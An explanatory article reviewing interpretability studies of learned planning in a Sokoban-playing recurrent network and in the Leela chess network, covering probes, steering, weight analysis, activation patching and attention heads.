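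A probe can find information in a network without finding what causes the agent's behavior. For example, a probe for which box the agent would push next had an F1 of 74%, slightly better than the 72% for agent directions, but steering with it succeeded only 5.5% of the time.

### Training, other networks and another game

The agent began to benefit from thinking time at about the stage of training when probes could decode its future moves. Bush and colleagues examined this link more closely by comparing 50 saved versions of the agent. They trained new probes for each version, because a change in behaviour also changes what the probes have to predict. For each version, they measured how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps, and how much its decoded plan improved between the first and last of the 15 extra passes. Versions whose plans improved more also tended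 to gain more solved levels. This links the benefit to refining plans and not just having them, but the evidence is a correlation within one training run.

Two other DRCs gave similar results. One had a single layer and nine passes per move, and the other had nine layers and a single pass, so repeated passes within a move are not essential. In the nine-layer agent, probes could clearly decode box plans only in layers 6 to 8. Steering boxes worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan but only one alters it.

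Bush and colleagues also tested a ResNet, which has no memory between moves and so cannot continue a plan from one move to the next. It can still refine a plan as information passes through its 24 blocks of layers. Probe accuracy rose until about the tenth block for box pushes and about the sixteenth for the agent's path, then fell. In two of the four levels the researchers illustrate, the network had a successful plan by the tenth block. Steering worked very well at the first block, where the probes were less accurate than they later became. The researchers call these results preliminary.

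Their prediction did not hold in Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. They trained a DRC the same way and probed it for Agent Approach Direction, but found little sign of that concept. After some experimentation, they found that probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or an edible ghost and changed considerably during play. In slides on the work, Bush and colleagues describe this as forward-facing planning with a dynamic horizon.

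The Mini PacMan result is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban result. The researchers chose the concept after their first choice failed, the probe scores were fairly low, and they report no steering experiments for this agent. They could not tell whether the network stored directions spread over neighbouring squares or only marked the squares it would visit, and they suspect that both versions of the concept merely correlate with whatever the network uses to plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents in a more open-ended environment, but Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

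## Reading the weights: how the Sokoban network builds and revises a plan

Probes can find a plan in the DRC's memory, and researchers can redirect the agent by rewriting that plan, but neither method shows how the network produces it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the DRC their group had released the year before. They published the final version of the paper in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Because the weights are the same on every level, a mechanism found in them should also operate on untested boards. Their account is the most detailed yet of the mechanism in a network that learned to plan, although they call it partial.

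### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the grid formed by one of those numbers across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. Many of them stand for a direction of movement, and Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. In a "box right" channel, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. A route is a trail of neighbouring squares, each active in the channel for the direction in which the box will leave it.

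They inspected every channel by hand and sorted the channels into seven groups:

| Group | What the channels represent | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave the square | 20 |
| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave the square | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more of these directions together | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, stored on the agent's square | 4 |
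| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Entity | Where the targets are, and sometimes the boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. The table simplifies these channels. Some mark a direction with a strongly negative activation instead of a positive one, and many store information a square or two away from the square it concerns.

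To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current positions of objects and the later moves of the boxes and the agent. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.48 for combined channels. It was not much lower for the unlabelled channels, at 0.40, so some of them may well carry part of the plan. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, since a simple linear prediction misses information such as routes that the network represented and then dropped.

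A plan sometimes needs two entries for the same square. The agent might have to push one box right from a square and, much later, push another box down from it. The network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term box channels predict pushes in the next ten steps very accurately, and the long-term channels cover later ones. Together they predict movements up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. (AUC is the probability that a channel is more active on a random square where the move will happen than on a random square where it won't.)

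Until the push to the right happens, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel on that square. After the push, the suppression ends and the "down" entry moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

The network turns this plan into a move in several stages. The agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. They also extend a path from the agent to the box. The grid-next-action channels then keep only the part of the plan on the agent's square, and the pooled-next-action channels spread the result across the board for the final layers to use. As the agent moves, the new positions of the agent and boxes cancel the steps just carried out.

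### Building a route

The network builds routes with its convolutional filters (kernels), which let a path channel affect others on the same square and its immediate neighbours.

Encoder kernels, which connect the picture of the board to the path channels, start the plan by activating the "down" channel on squares just below a box and just above a target. They do the same for the other directions. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces of path. The grids below simplify one of the paper's examples, in which a box (B) on open floor has two equally good routes to a target (T). Each arrow shows which way the agent will push a box from that square.

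```
 1. Start        2. Extend       3. Choose

 B → · ·         B → → ↓         B · · ·
 ↓ · · ·         ↓ · · ↓         ↓ · · ·
 · · · ↓         ↓ · · ↓         ↓ · · ·
 · · → T         → → → T         → → → T
```

In the first grid, two pieces lead away from the box and two lead towards the target. The box's square is active in both the "right" and "down" channels. In the second grid, the pieces have grown until they meet at the corners. In the third, only one route remains.

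For two directions, with a single channel for each, the rule can be boiled down to one line. Let $R_{x,y}$ and $D_{x,y}$ be the activations of the "right" and "down" channels on the square in column $x$ and row $y$, counting rows from the top. Before the network squashes the result into a limited range, the new value of the "right" channel is roughly

$$R'_{x,y} = w\,(R_{x-1,y}+R_{x+1,y}) + u\,(D_{x,y-1}+D_{x+1,y}) + k\,R_{x,y} - v\,D_{x,y} - s_{x,y}.$$

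The terms with $w$ extend a route in a straight line, either forward or backward. In forward extension, if the agent will push a box right from the square on the left, the box will arrive at the current square and can continue right. In backward extension, if a box has to leave the square on the right by moving right, it could get there by a push from the current square. These kernels explain how routes grow from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had seen in their probe maps.

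The terms with $u$ add turns. A box pushed down onto this square could go right next, and a box that has to go down from the square on the right could get to that square by a push from this one. The turning weights are smaller than the straight ones, so the network tends to plan a turn only where the box can no longer go straight.

The terms with $k$ and $v$ determine which route prevails. Each direction reinforces itself on a square and suppresses the others (winner-takes-all). In the paper's example, the two routes start with similar strengths, but "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. By the last pass before the agent's second move, "down" dominates on the box's square, and the other route then fades. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. Only short-term channels compete, so a long-term channel can store a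 later push without suppressing the current one.

Finally, $s$ is a stopping signal. Without it, a route would continue through the target or into a wall. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values on those squares.

### Backing out of a dead end

The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones. If a route runs into a wall, the stopping signal makes the value at its last square negative, and the same weights that extended the route spread the negative value back along it. The network therefore needs no separate mechanism for abandoning a route.

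The researchers started with a simpler network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes how it solved mazes by filling dead ends with negative values. A junction became negative if all the branches that had reached it were negative, and positive if at least one was positive.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the Sokoban network revised a route in a 20×20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the weights for going straight are larger, then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall to the junction and weakened the straight option. The route then grew along the other branch and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network tried to connect the two routes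 through the wall.

They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after the activation on a neighbouring square had been negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the fact that short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, including competition between directions and avoiding deadlocks.

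The test has a weakness. Flipping a negative value to a positive one also adds support for the route, because the extension kernels spread the new value too. Setting the negative value to zero would have shown more clearly whether it caused the fall.

### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should hurt the agent's performance far more than erasing the memory of other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing the values in a group of channels with those they would have had if the network had started from a blank memory one step earlier. The channels could still respond to the recent board but lost everything they had built up before it. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To account for the difference in group size, the researchers also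 tried random sets of 37 path channels, which gave a reduction of 41.3%. Most of the memory the agent needs to solve these levels is therefore in the path channels, though the others hold some.

They also edited channels according to their labels to change the agent's next action. The table compares the success rates over 10,000 moves with those for their group's earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
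|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels' near-perfect scores are unsurprising because these channels are so close to the output. For boxes, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement is much larger for the agent's own path. The agent-movement score would probably be higher if it excluded moments when the agent was pushing a box, because the box channels determine the move at those moments.

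Any single network might have learned an unusual solution, so the researchers examined four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights. They found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original (a narrower count than the 59 above). All four had the straight extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. The original network had this pattern after 19 million of its two billion training steps, well within the period when most of the benefit of thinking time appeared. All five networks share an architecture, so these results cannot show whether a transformer or a ResNet would learn the same method.

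Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the network on a board far larger than the 10×10 boards, including outer walls, on which it was trained. The network's routes fade after about 10 to 15 squares because each extension passes on slightly too little activation. On a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, the route died out before it connected. If weak activation caused this failure, slightly larger weights should fix it. When they scaled up the kernels that carry activations from one layer or pass to the next, the agent solved the level. Scaling the same kernels by a factor of 1.2 also let it solve winding levels of up to 25×25. The paper is inconsistent about the factor used for the 40×40 level. The main text gives 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the agent stuck in a loop at 1.4.

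This success is good evidence because the repair followed from a diagnosis of the failure. It is less specific evidence about the extension kernels, because the researchers scaled up many other weights along with them. They also had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only 10×10 boards, with a small probe that reads the next move from the network's memory. The probe matches the original network's moves only 77.9% of the time, so the result applies to the part of the network that plans, not to the complete agent.

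### Gaps in the explanation

The clean extension pattern appears in the average of many kernels, but most individual kernels do not match it. The mechanism may be spread across many irregular weights that add up to the pattern, or those weights may also do something else.

The paper is also inconsistent about the 21 unlabelled channels. A table in the appendix describes them as "not very useful", but the main text reports that they are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. The researchers call them heuristics and suspect that they influence the plan by strengthening or weakening routes. To simplify the analysis, the researchers also mostly ignored the cell state, a second store of memory that each layer has besides the activations described here. Replacing it with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%.

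Several kinds of behaviour remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, then returns to the first to save steps, and the researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which route the network picks. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, but only when a box and its target are within 10 to 15 squares of each other.

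A larger gap is how the network discovers that one box should move aside for another, as in Bush and colleagues' corridor levels. Extension, stopping and backtracking explain only how it finds a route for one box around fixed obstacles. The unlabelled channels may handle some of the interactions between boxes.

Hand-labelling 96 channels is slow, and *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, suggests using the network as a test case for automating interpretability. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans. The AI agents recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings but missed that the Sokoban agent builds its routes from both ends.

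### Planning or "planning-like"?

The slides describe the network as having a "planning-like" capability and "sort of a value function". The hedges are reasonable because the network represents both consequences and value in an unusual way.

An ordinary planning program has a transition model, which takes a complete position and an action and returns the next position. The extension kernels contain part of such a model, since they encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. But the network never represents the whole board as it would look after the push. It treats each box separately and predicts only where that box can go next.

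A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a position. The paper compares the strength of a route's activations to a value function because strength spreads along the route, falls when the route fails and determines which route the network picks. But strength doesn't measure reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step in training, yet the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects first.

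The researchers demonstrated this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that route reached the target with a stronger activation. The same mechanism may explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a newly opened shortcut. Once a route is selected, it suppresses the alternatives, and the path channels don't register that an alternative is shorter.

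By Bush and colleagues' definition, the network still plans. It forms sequences of future pushes, drops those that run into walls, and acts on what is left. It evaluates routes mostly on whether they work, and much less on how good they are. The case for calling this search is weaker. Two routes can coexist and compete, but the winner may simply be the one that connected first. Taufeeque and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, and this mechanism supports that doubt.

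They nevertheless present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimises for a goal, which may differ from the goal of its training. The DRC does work towards getting boxes onto targets, though it departs slightly from the reward it was trained on because it doesn't favour shorter paths. But its goal appears to be built into kernels that start routes at targets and stop them there. This makes the network useful for practising how to find a goal inside a network, but much simpler than a system that could apply the same planning process to many different goals.

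## Activation patching: future moves in the Leela chess network

The Sokoban network can build a route gradually because it applies the same weights repeatedly and keeps its memory between moves. Leela has no such memory, and each of its 15 layers has its own weights. If it looks ahead, it has to do so in a single pass from the board to the move. Jenner and colleagues found that in difficult chess puzzles, Leela's choice of move often depends on information about the move it will make after the opponent's reply.

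### The network and its training

The version of Leela in the study has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 language model. Its input specifies which piece, if any, stands on each square. It also lists, for each square, the squares that some kind of piece could reach from there in one move, so Leela doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch.

Leela stores 768 numbers for each square. In each layer, attention heads move information between squares, and then a small network processes each square separately. These networks are narrower than usual for a transformer, so Leela relies heavily on attention.

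At the end, Leela computes two vectors for every square, one for the square as the start of a move and one for it as the end. Leaving aside pawn promotion, the score for moving a piece from square $s$ to square $t$ is

$$\ell_{s\to t}=\mathbf{a}_s^\top \mathbf{b}_t,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_s$ is the start vector of $s$ and $\mathbf{b}_t$ is the end vector of $t$. A softmax over the legal moves turns these scores into probabilities. The score of a move therefore depends only on what the network has stored on two squares by the last layer.

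Leela learned to play from the results of tree search. A search program guided by a network plays games against itself, and examines promising moves more often than poor ones. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe what the policy network learns from these games. If the search visited move $m$ a total of $N(m)$ times, the target probability for that move is

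$$\pi(m)=\frac{N(m)}{\sum_{m'}N(m')}.$$

Training pushes the network's probabilities towards these targets. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on Leela's architecture, describes the general method as distilling a network's play with search back into the network. An earlier network guided the search used to train the version that Jenner and colleagues studied.

The targets record which moves the search favoured, but not the lines it examined. Leela could match the targets by learning to do some of the calculation itself or by learning which kinds of move a search tends to favour. Still, Leela learned from a search that looked ahead, whereas the Sokoban agent learned only from rewards, so learned look-ahead is a little less surprising in Leela.

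Before studying the network, Jenner and colleagues trained it a little further, until it behaved the same with or without a history of earlier positions. Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, and inventing a plausible history for every altered position would have been difficult. Leaving the history blank in the original network usually made little difference, but it sometimes changed the output a lot for no clear reason. The retrained network was as strong as the original.

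### Choosing puzzles with a weaker network

Even strong human players judge many positions without calculating, so the researchers wanted positions in which calculation was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and an annotated principal variation. They count each player's turn as a separate move. In their example puzzle, the knight sacrifice on g6 is therefore the first move, the pawn's capture is the second, and the rook's mating move from d4 to h4 is the third.

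They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much weaker network gives none of the player's moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela gives every one of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved because they needed to know which line to look for. Each puzzle has only one right line. Leela might also look ahead in a puzzle it gets wrong, but it could be following any of many lines. They set the condition on the opponent's reply for the same reason.

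The weaker network, Little Demon 2, is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters. Leela is about 280 times larger and can store far more patterns, so a puzzle that Little Demon 2 cannot solve does not necessarily require look-ahead. The filter removes puzzles that very simple heuristics can solve but keeps those that need complicated heuristics.

Filtering also changes the mix of puzzles. In the original set, the first two moves land on the same square in 47% of puzzles, usually because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. After filtering, the figure is 83%. The study's averages therefore mostly describe how Leela handles sacrifices.

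The researchers report that they chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on their experimental results. However, early results did lead them to filter with a weaker network. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that the first experiments on ordinary puzzles gave promising but very noisy results, often with small effects, and that the filter made them "instantly cleaner". Filtering this way is reasonable for finding a mechanism, but we can infer little from the effect sizes about chess positions in general.

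### Changing one detail of the position

Activation patching needs a second position to take activations from. When the researchers used another puzzle from the dataset, so many parts of the network seemed to matter that the results did not help them isolate specific ones. Small manual changes to the original position worked better if they spoiled the best move for a non-obvious reason. The researchers used the weaker network to automate the search for such changes.

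For each puzzle, their program generates a few hundred altered positions, each made by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. It keeps a position only if Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10% while the weaker network's log odds for that move fall by at most 0.2. The log odds of a move with probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The program also rejects alterations that greatly improve the player's position, since these may just have made another move even better. Of the remaining positions, it picks the one that changes the weaker network's move probabilities least.

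In the example puzzle, the altered position has a piece on h6, where it would block a rook on h4 from attacking the king on h8. The knight move to g6 looks much as it did before, but the checkmate that justified it no longer works.

Patching with such a pair of positions identifies the parts of Leela that respond to this difference. These are the parts that help it outperform the weaker network, so they are good places to search for look-ahead. They could also contain elaborate heuristics that a network of 390,000 parameters is too small to hold.

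### The square of a later move

Leela's score for a move depends on the move's start and end squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores *future* moves on the squares they involve. To test this, they ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced one square's activations after one layer with those from the altered position. They measured how far the log odds of the correct first move fell.

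In the example, the most important square changes with depth. In early layers it is h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In late layers it is g6, which the final layers use to score the knight move. The researchers expected both effects from the architecture. In the middle layers it is h4, where nothing will happen until White's turn after the knight move.

The averages over the whole dataset show the same pattern. Patching the target square of the third move after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the target square of the first move. These maxima averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the most damaging of about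 61 squares in each puzzle, whereas the principal variation fixes the third-move square in advance.

The guess about location was only partly right. Patching the squares where pieces start their moves, such as d4 in the example, had no comparable effect, and neither did patching the squares of the opponent's reply. The researchers are not sure why. The reply may matter little because it is usually obvious in these puzzles, or because losing information about the opponent's best reply would not make Leela rate its own first move lower. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found that in the deeper layers of a newer Leela network, information about a move gathers on both its start and end squares, but that result concerns the move Leela is about to make, not a later one.

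The paper presents the guess as a hypothesis that the results then support, though according to Jenner's post, patching was one of the group's early experiments and the importance of the third-move square surprised them. They had a reason to look at individual squares, but they do not seem to have confidently predicted which one would stand out.

The importance of h4 does not show that Leela works through the moves one by one. A commenter on Jenner's post argued that the network could have learned the whole combination as a pattern, in which a knight move to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8, a rook can reach the h-file, and no black piece guards h4. Such a network would also need information about h4 and would play worse without it. In reply, Jenner pointed mainly to the attention heads, some of which seem to do the same job in a wide range of positions.

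### L12H12: from the later move to the present one

If information about the third move is on h4, something has to bring it to g6 before the network scores the knight move. To find out what, the researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

For any position, an attention head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other. In L12H12, the weight for carrying information from the third-move square to the first-move square was often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of all 4,096. Georgiev had noticed this head while exploring.

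To test the conjecture about the head, the group set that one weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, so it is striking that one can matter this much. The head's location also fits the patching results, since the third-move square is important around layers 10 and 11 and the first-move square matters most after layer 12.

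Jenner and colleagues describe this head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of the moves on the board, since the network does all of this within one forward pass. In the rest of the puzzles, removing the weight had a smaller effect, so either other heads carry the same information or Leela can find many of these moves without that information.

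The result also depends heavily on the type of puzzle. When the first two moves land on different squares, the comparison reverses, and removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one. The head as a whole matters much less in these puzzles. The researchers checked whether it was sending information to the square of the opponent's reply instead, but cutting that connection had even less effect. They suggest the head may have a different function in such positions. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later confirmed that among puzzles with three moves, L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the player continues elsewhere. The evidence that this head contributes to look-ahead is therefore good for one common kind of tactic but weak for others.

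### Piece-movement heads: what the later move would do

Jenner and colleagues found attention heads that could help the network work out what a piece would attack after a move, such as what a rook would attack from h4. They inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. They call these piece-movement heads.

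They left out the other pieces for practical reasons. Few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move, different heads seem to handle a pawn's ordinary moves and its captures, and Leela seems to handle queens mostly by combining its rook and bishop heads.

The researchers then tested whether Leela uses these heads to work out the consequences of the third move. If that move was a rook move, they blocked all information leaving its target square through the rook heads, with one exception. They left the connection to the rook's starting square intact, so that Leela could still represent the move itself. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4. (The example only illustrates the method. The experiment used puzzles that continue beyond the third move, since a checkmate leaves no further consequences to work out.)

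In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The combination of square and piece type matters, as one would expect if Leela considers what a rook on h4 would do.

This intervention affected many more puzzles than cutting the single connection in L12H12, but it also removed many more connections. The heads probably have simpler uses too, such as representing what the pieces attack now. A large pattern-based system could use them to check the conditions for a combination. But it would have to check those conditions for the piece that will arrive on the square, which is closer to look-ahead than applying a rule about the current position.

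### Reading the third move with a probe

The interventions show that Leela depends on the activations at the third-move square, but not that those activations encode which move is coming. The group's first idea for the project was to probe for future board positions. This was difficult because a future position can be described in many ways, and a simple probe may work with one description but fail with another. It was also unclear what such a probe should predict when several futures were plausible.

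L12H12 suggested a narrower target. An attention head decides how strongly to connect two squares by comparing their activations, so the researchers built a probe that makes the same kind of comparison. Let $t_1$ be the target square of the first move, which they read from Leela's output, and $t_3$ the target square of the third. With $\mathbf{h}_y$ for the activations on square $y$ after a given layer, the probe estimates

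$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1}+c\right).$$

The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ each reduce a square's 768 numbers to 32, and $c$ is a learned constant. The probe gives a high score to a square whose reduced activations match those of the first-move square. The probe is bilinear because its score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares. A second probe of the same form starts from $t_3$ and predicts which square the piece will come from.

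The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the copy of Leela with random weights.

The gap shows that the probe relies on something Leela learned, but not that Leela had already computed the third move. A trained network also represents the present position much better than a random network does, including, for example, which squares each side controls, and a probe might predict the third move from that. The puzzles also make the task easier, because each has a single best line that Leela is known to play. A probe trained on the activations of Little Demon 2 would have been a useful further control.

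Jenner told Filan that, without the other experiments, he would have found the probe result very suggestive but hard to interpret. The probe is plainly about future moves, but it only shows a correlation. The interventions provide causal evidence, though connecting that evidence to future moves takes some interpretation. Both methods identify the same squares and the same part of the network.

The group had no result like the steering experiments in Sokoban. They could make Leela miss its best move, but they could not use the probe to make it prepare for a different one. Doing so would have been better evidence that the information on h4 represents a particular plan.

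Jenner and colleagues also repeated the interventions using Leela's estimate of its winning chances instead of its move probabilities. The results were similar, and L12H12 was again important. Both outputs depend on the same 15 layers, so this checks the measurement but is not an independent replication.

### One line of play, in selected positions

Because all of these experiments follow a single line of play, they don't show whether Leela searches. It might consider one promising line and, if that fails, fall back on a safe move without comparing it with alternatives. Jenner suspects that Leela does sometimes compare lines, and described to Filan an informal trial that supports this. In a few positions, two different first moves led to much the same checkmate. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers interfered with one of these moves, but when they interfered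 with both, its evaluation fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as expected if Leela needs only one of the mates to work. They never tested this systematically, because suitable positions were hard to find automatically.

The researchers also do not know what algorithm Leela uses. They have identified some of the squares and connections involved, but have nothing comparable to the account of how the Sokoban network extends a route and backs out of a dead end. Jenner had expected evidence of search to be hard to find without understanding the network well, but he found it surprisingly easy to show look-ahead while learning little about how it works.

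The experiments also do not show how much of Leela's strength depends on look-ahead. According to Jenner's post, the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles, and much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in ordinary positions. The researchers also examined by hand several of the selected puzzles that showed no effect and could usually explain why, but Jenner acknowledged that these explanations might not convince a sceptic. His best guess is that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics already find the right move in many positions, so removing the look-ahead there changes nothing.

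## Repeat experiments on Leela: longer lines, alternative moves and overridden solutions

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and looked mainly at its third move. Two later studies repeated the original tests (patching squares, cutting attention connections and probing) and extended them, one to longer lines and positions with two promising moves, and the other to puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

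### Later moves and types of puzzle

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each puzzle's label has one digit per move, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6, and the rook then lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. Cruz separately analysed every type with at least 50 puzzles, which revealed differences that an average over all puzzles hides.

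In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move lowered the log odds of the correct first move. The size of the effect depended on the last three moves:

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
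| The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | 11233 | Weak |

The order was the same for the third move in three-move puzzles, and roughly the same for the seventh move in longer ones. Cruz infers that Leela handles moves at different distances with similar mechanisms. Cruz found this pattern in the data rather than predicting it in advance, and L12H12 doesn't follow it in a few types of puzzle. Still, if Leela had learned a separate rule for each combination, we would have no particular reason to expect the same order two moves later.

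L12H12, the head that carries information from the third-move square to the first, also worked over longer distances. It carried information from the fifth-move square directly to the first in 11223 and 11234 puzzles, and to the third in 11223 and 12223 puzzles. These results do not establish that Leela works back through the line one move at a time. A head makes all its transfers at once, so L12H12 cannot pass the information it brings to the third-move square on to the first. A head in a later layer would have to do that, and Cruz reports no test of such a relay.

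Different heads matter in different positions. L12H12 matters most in type 112 puzzles, where patching it lowered the log odds by 0.73 on average, and it was especially important when the line ended in checkmate. L12H17 mattered more in longer lines without a checkmate. No single head stood out in type 122 and 123 puzzles, so it is still unclear how information about the third move reaches the first-move square. The results look more like a collection of specialised mechanisms for common tactical patterns, some of which also work further along a line, than like one general look-ahead procedure. A general procedure would not obviously need to treat these cases differently.

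The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Cruz writes that Leela can process information "up to seven moves ahead", but this counts the present move and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is only the player's fourth. In puzzles of type 1123456, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than a probe on a network with random weights. Cruz suggests this is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The choice of puzzles may also have weakened the result. To collect 2,200 seven-move puzzles, Cruz had to relax the filters and required Leela to favour only the first three moves of the annotated line. In some puzzles, Leela may have been following a different continuation by move seven.

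The probes also help with a question left over from the original study, in which patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect. Cruz found the same for the second and fourth moves, but probes could recover the opponent's moves with high accuracy. The information therefore seems to be present even though patching detects little direct use of it. (For the second move this is less impressive, because probes on the random network also did fairly well.)

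### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves at least a 30% probability. Each first move also had to lead to a clear reply and third move, and the two first moves and two third moves had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded puzzles that ended in checkmate because Leela seems to handle those differently. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these criteria, and the groups in the published comparisons contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

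With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the third-move square of line B often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, but they are what we would expect if how strongly Leela favors each first move depends on that move's continuation.

These results do not show that Leela weighs the lines against each other internally. Move probabilities must add up to one, so making one of the two leading moves less likely makes the other more likely, even if the network processes the two lines separately. L12H12 does seem to process them separately in these puzzles. It moved information from each third-move square to the first-move square of the same line, with little sign of transfers between lines. Such transfers did appear in a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, where two different first moves both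 forced mate. However, these positions may be unlike anything in Leela's training, and Leela did not always choose one of the mating moves.

This is search only in a limited sense. Leela represents at least two lines, and its choice of first move depends on both. There is no evidence that it considers several replies to the same move, scores the position at the end of each line, or carries those scores back to the start, as a chess engine's tree search does. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Two learned patterns, each favouring its own first move, could produce similar results.

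### Reading a move from every layer

The original study and Cruz's analysis both relied mostly on puzzles that Leela solves, so they leave open what happens to the look-ahead when Leela plays the wrong move. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) first studied how Leela's choice of move develops from layer to layer. They later expanded the paper and retitled it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

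Their main tool was the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the numbers it receives, so activations in the middle of the network have roughly the same format as those at the end. Researchers can therefore skip the remaining layers, feed the activations into the final stage, and see which output scores highest.

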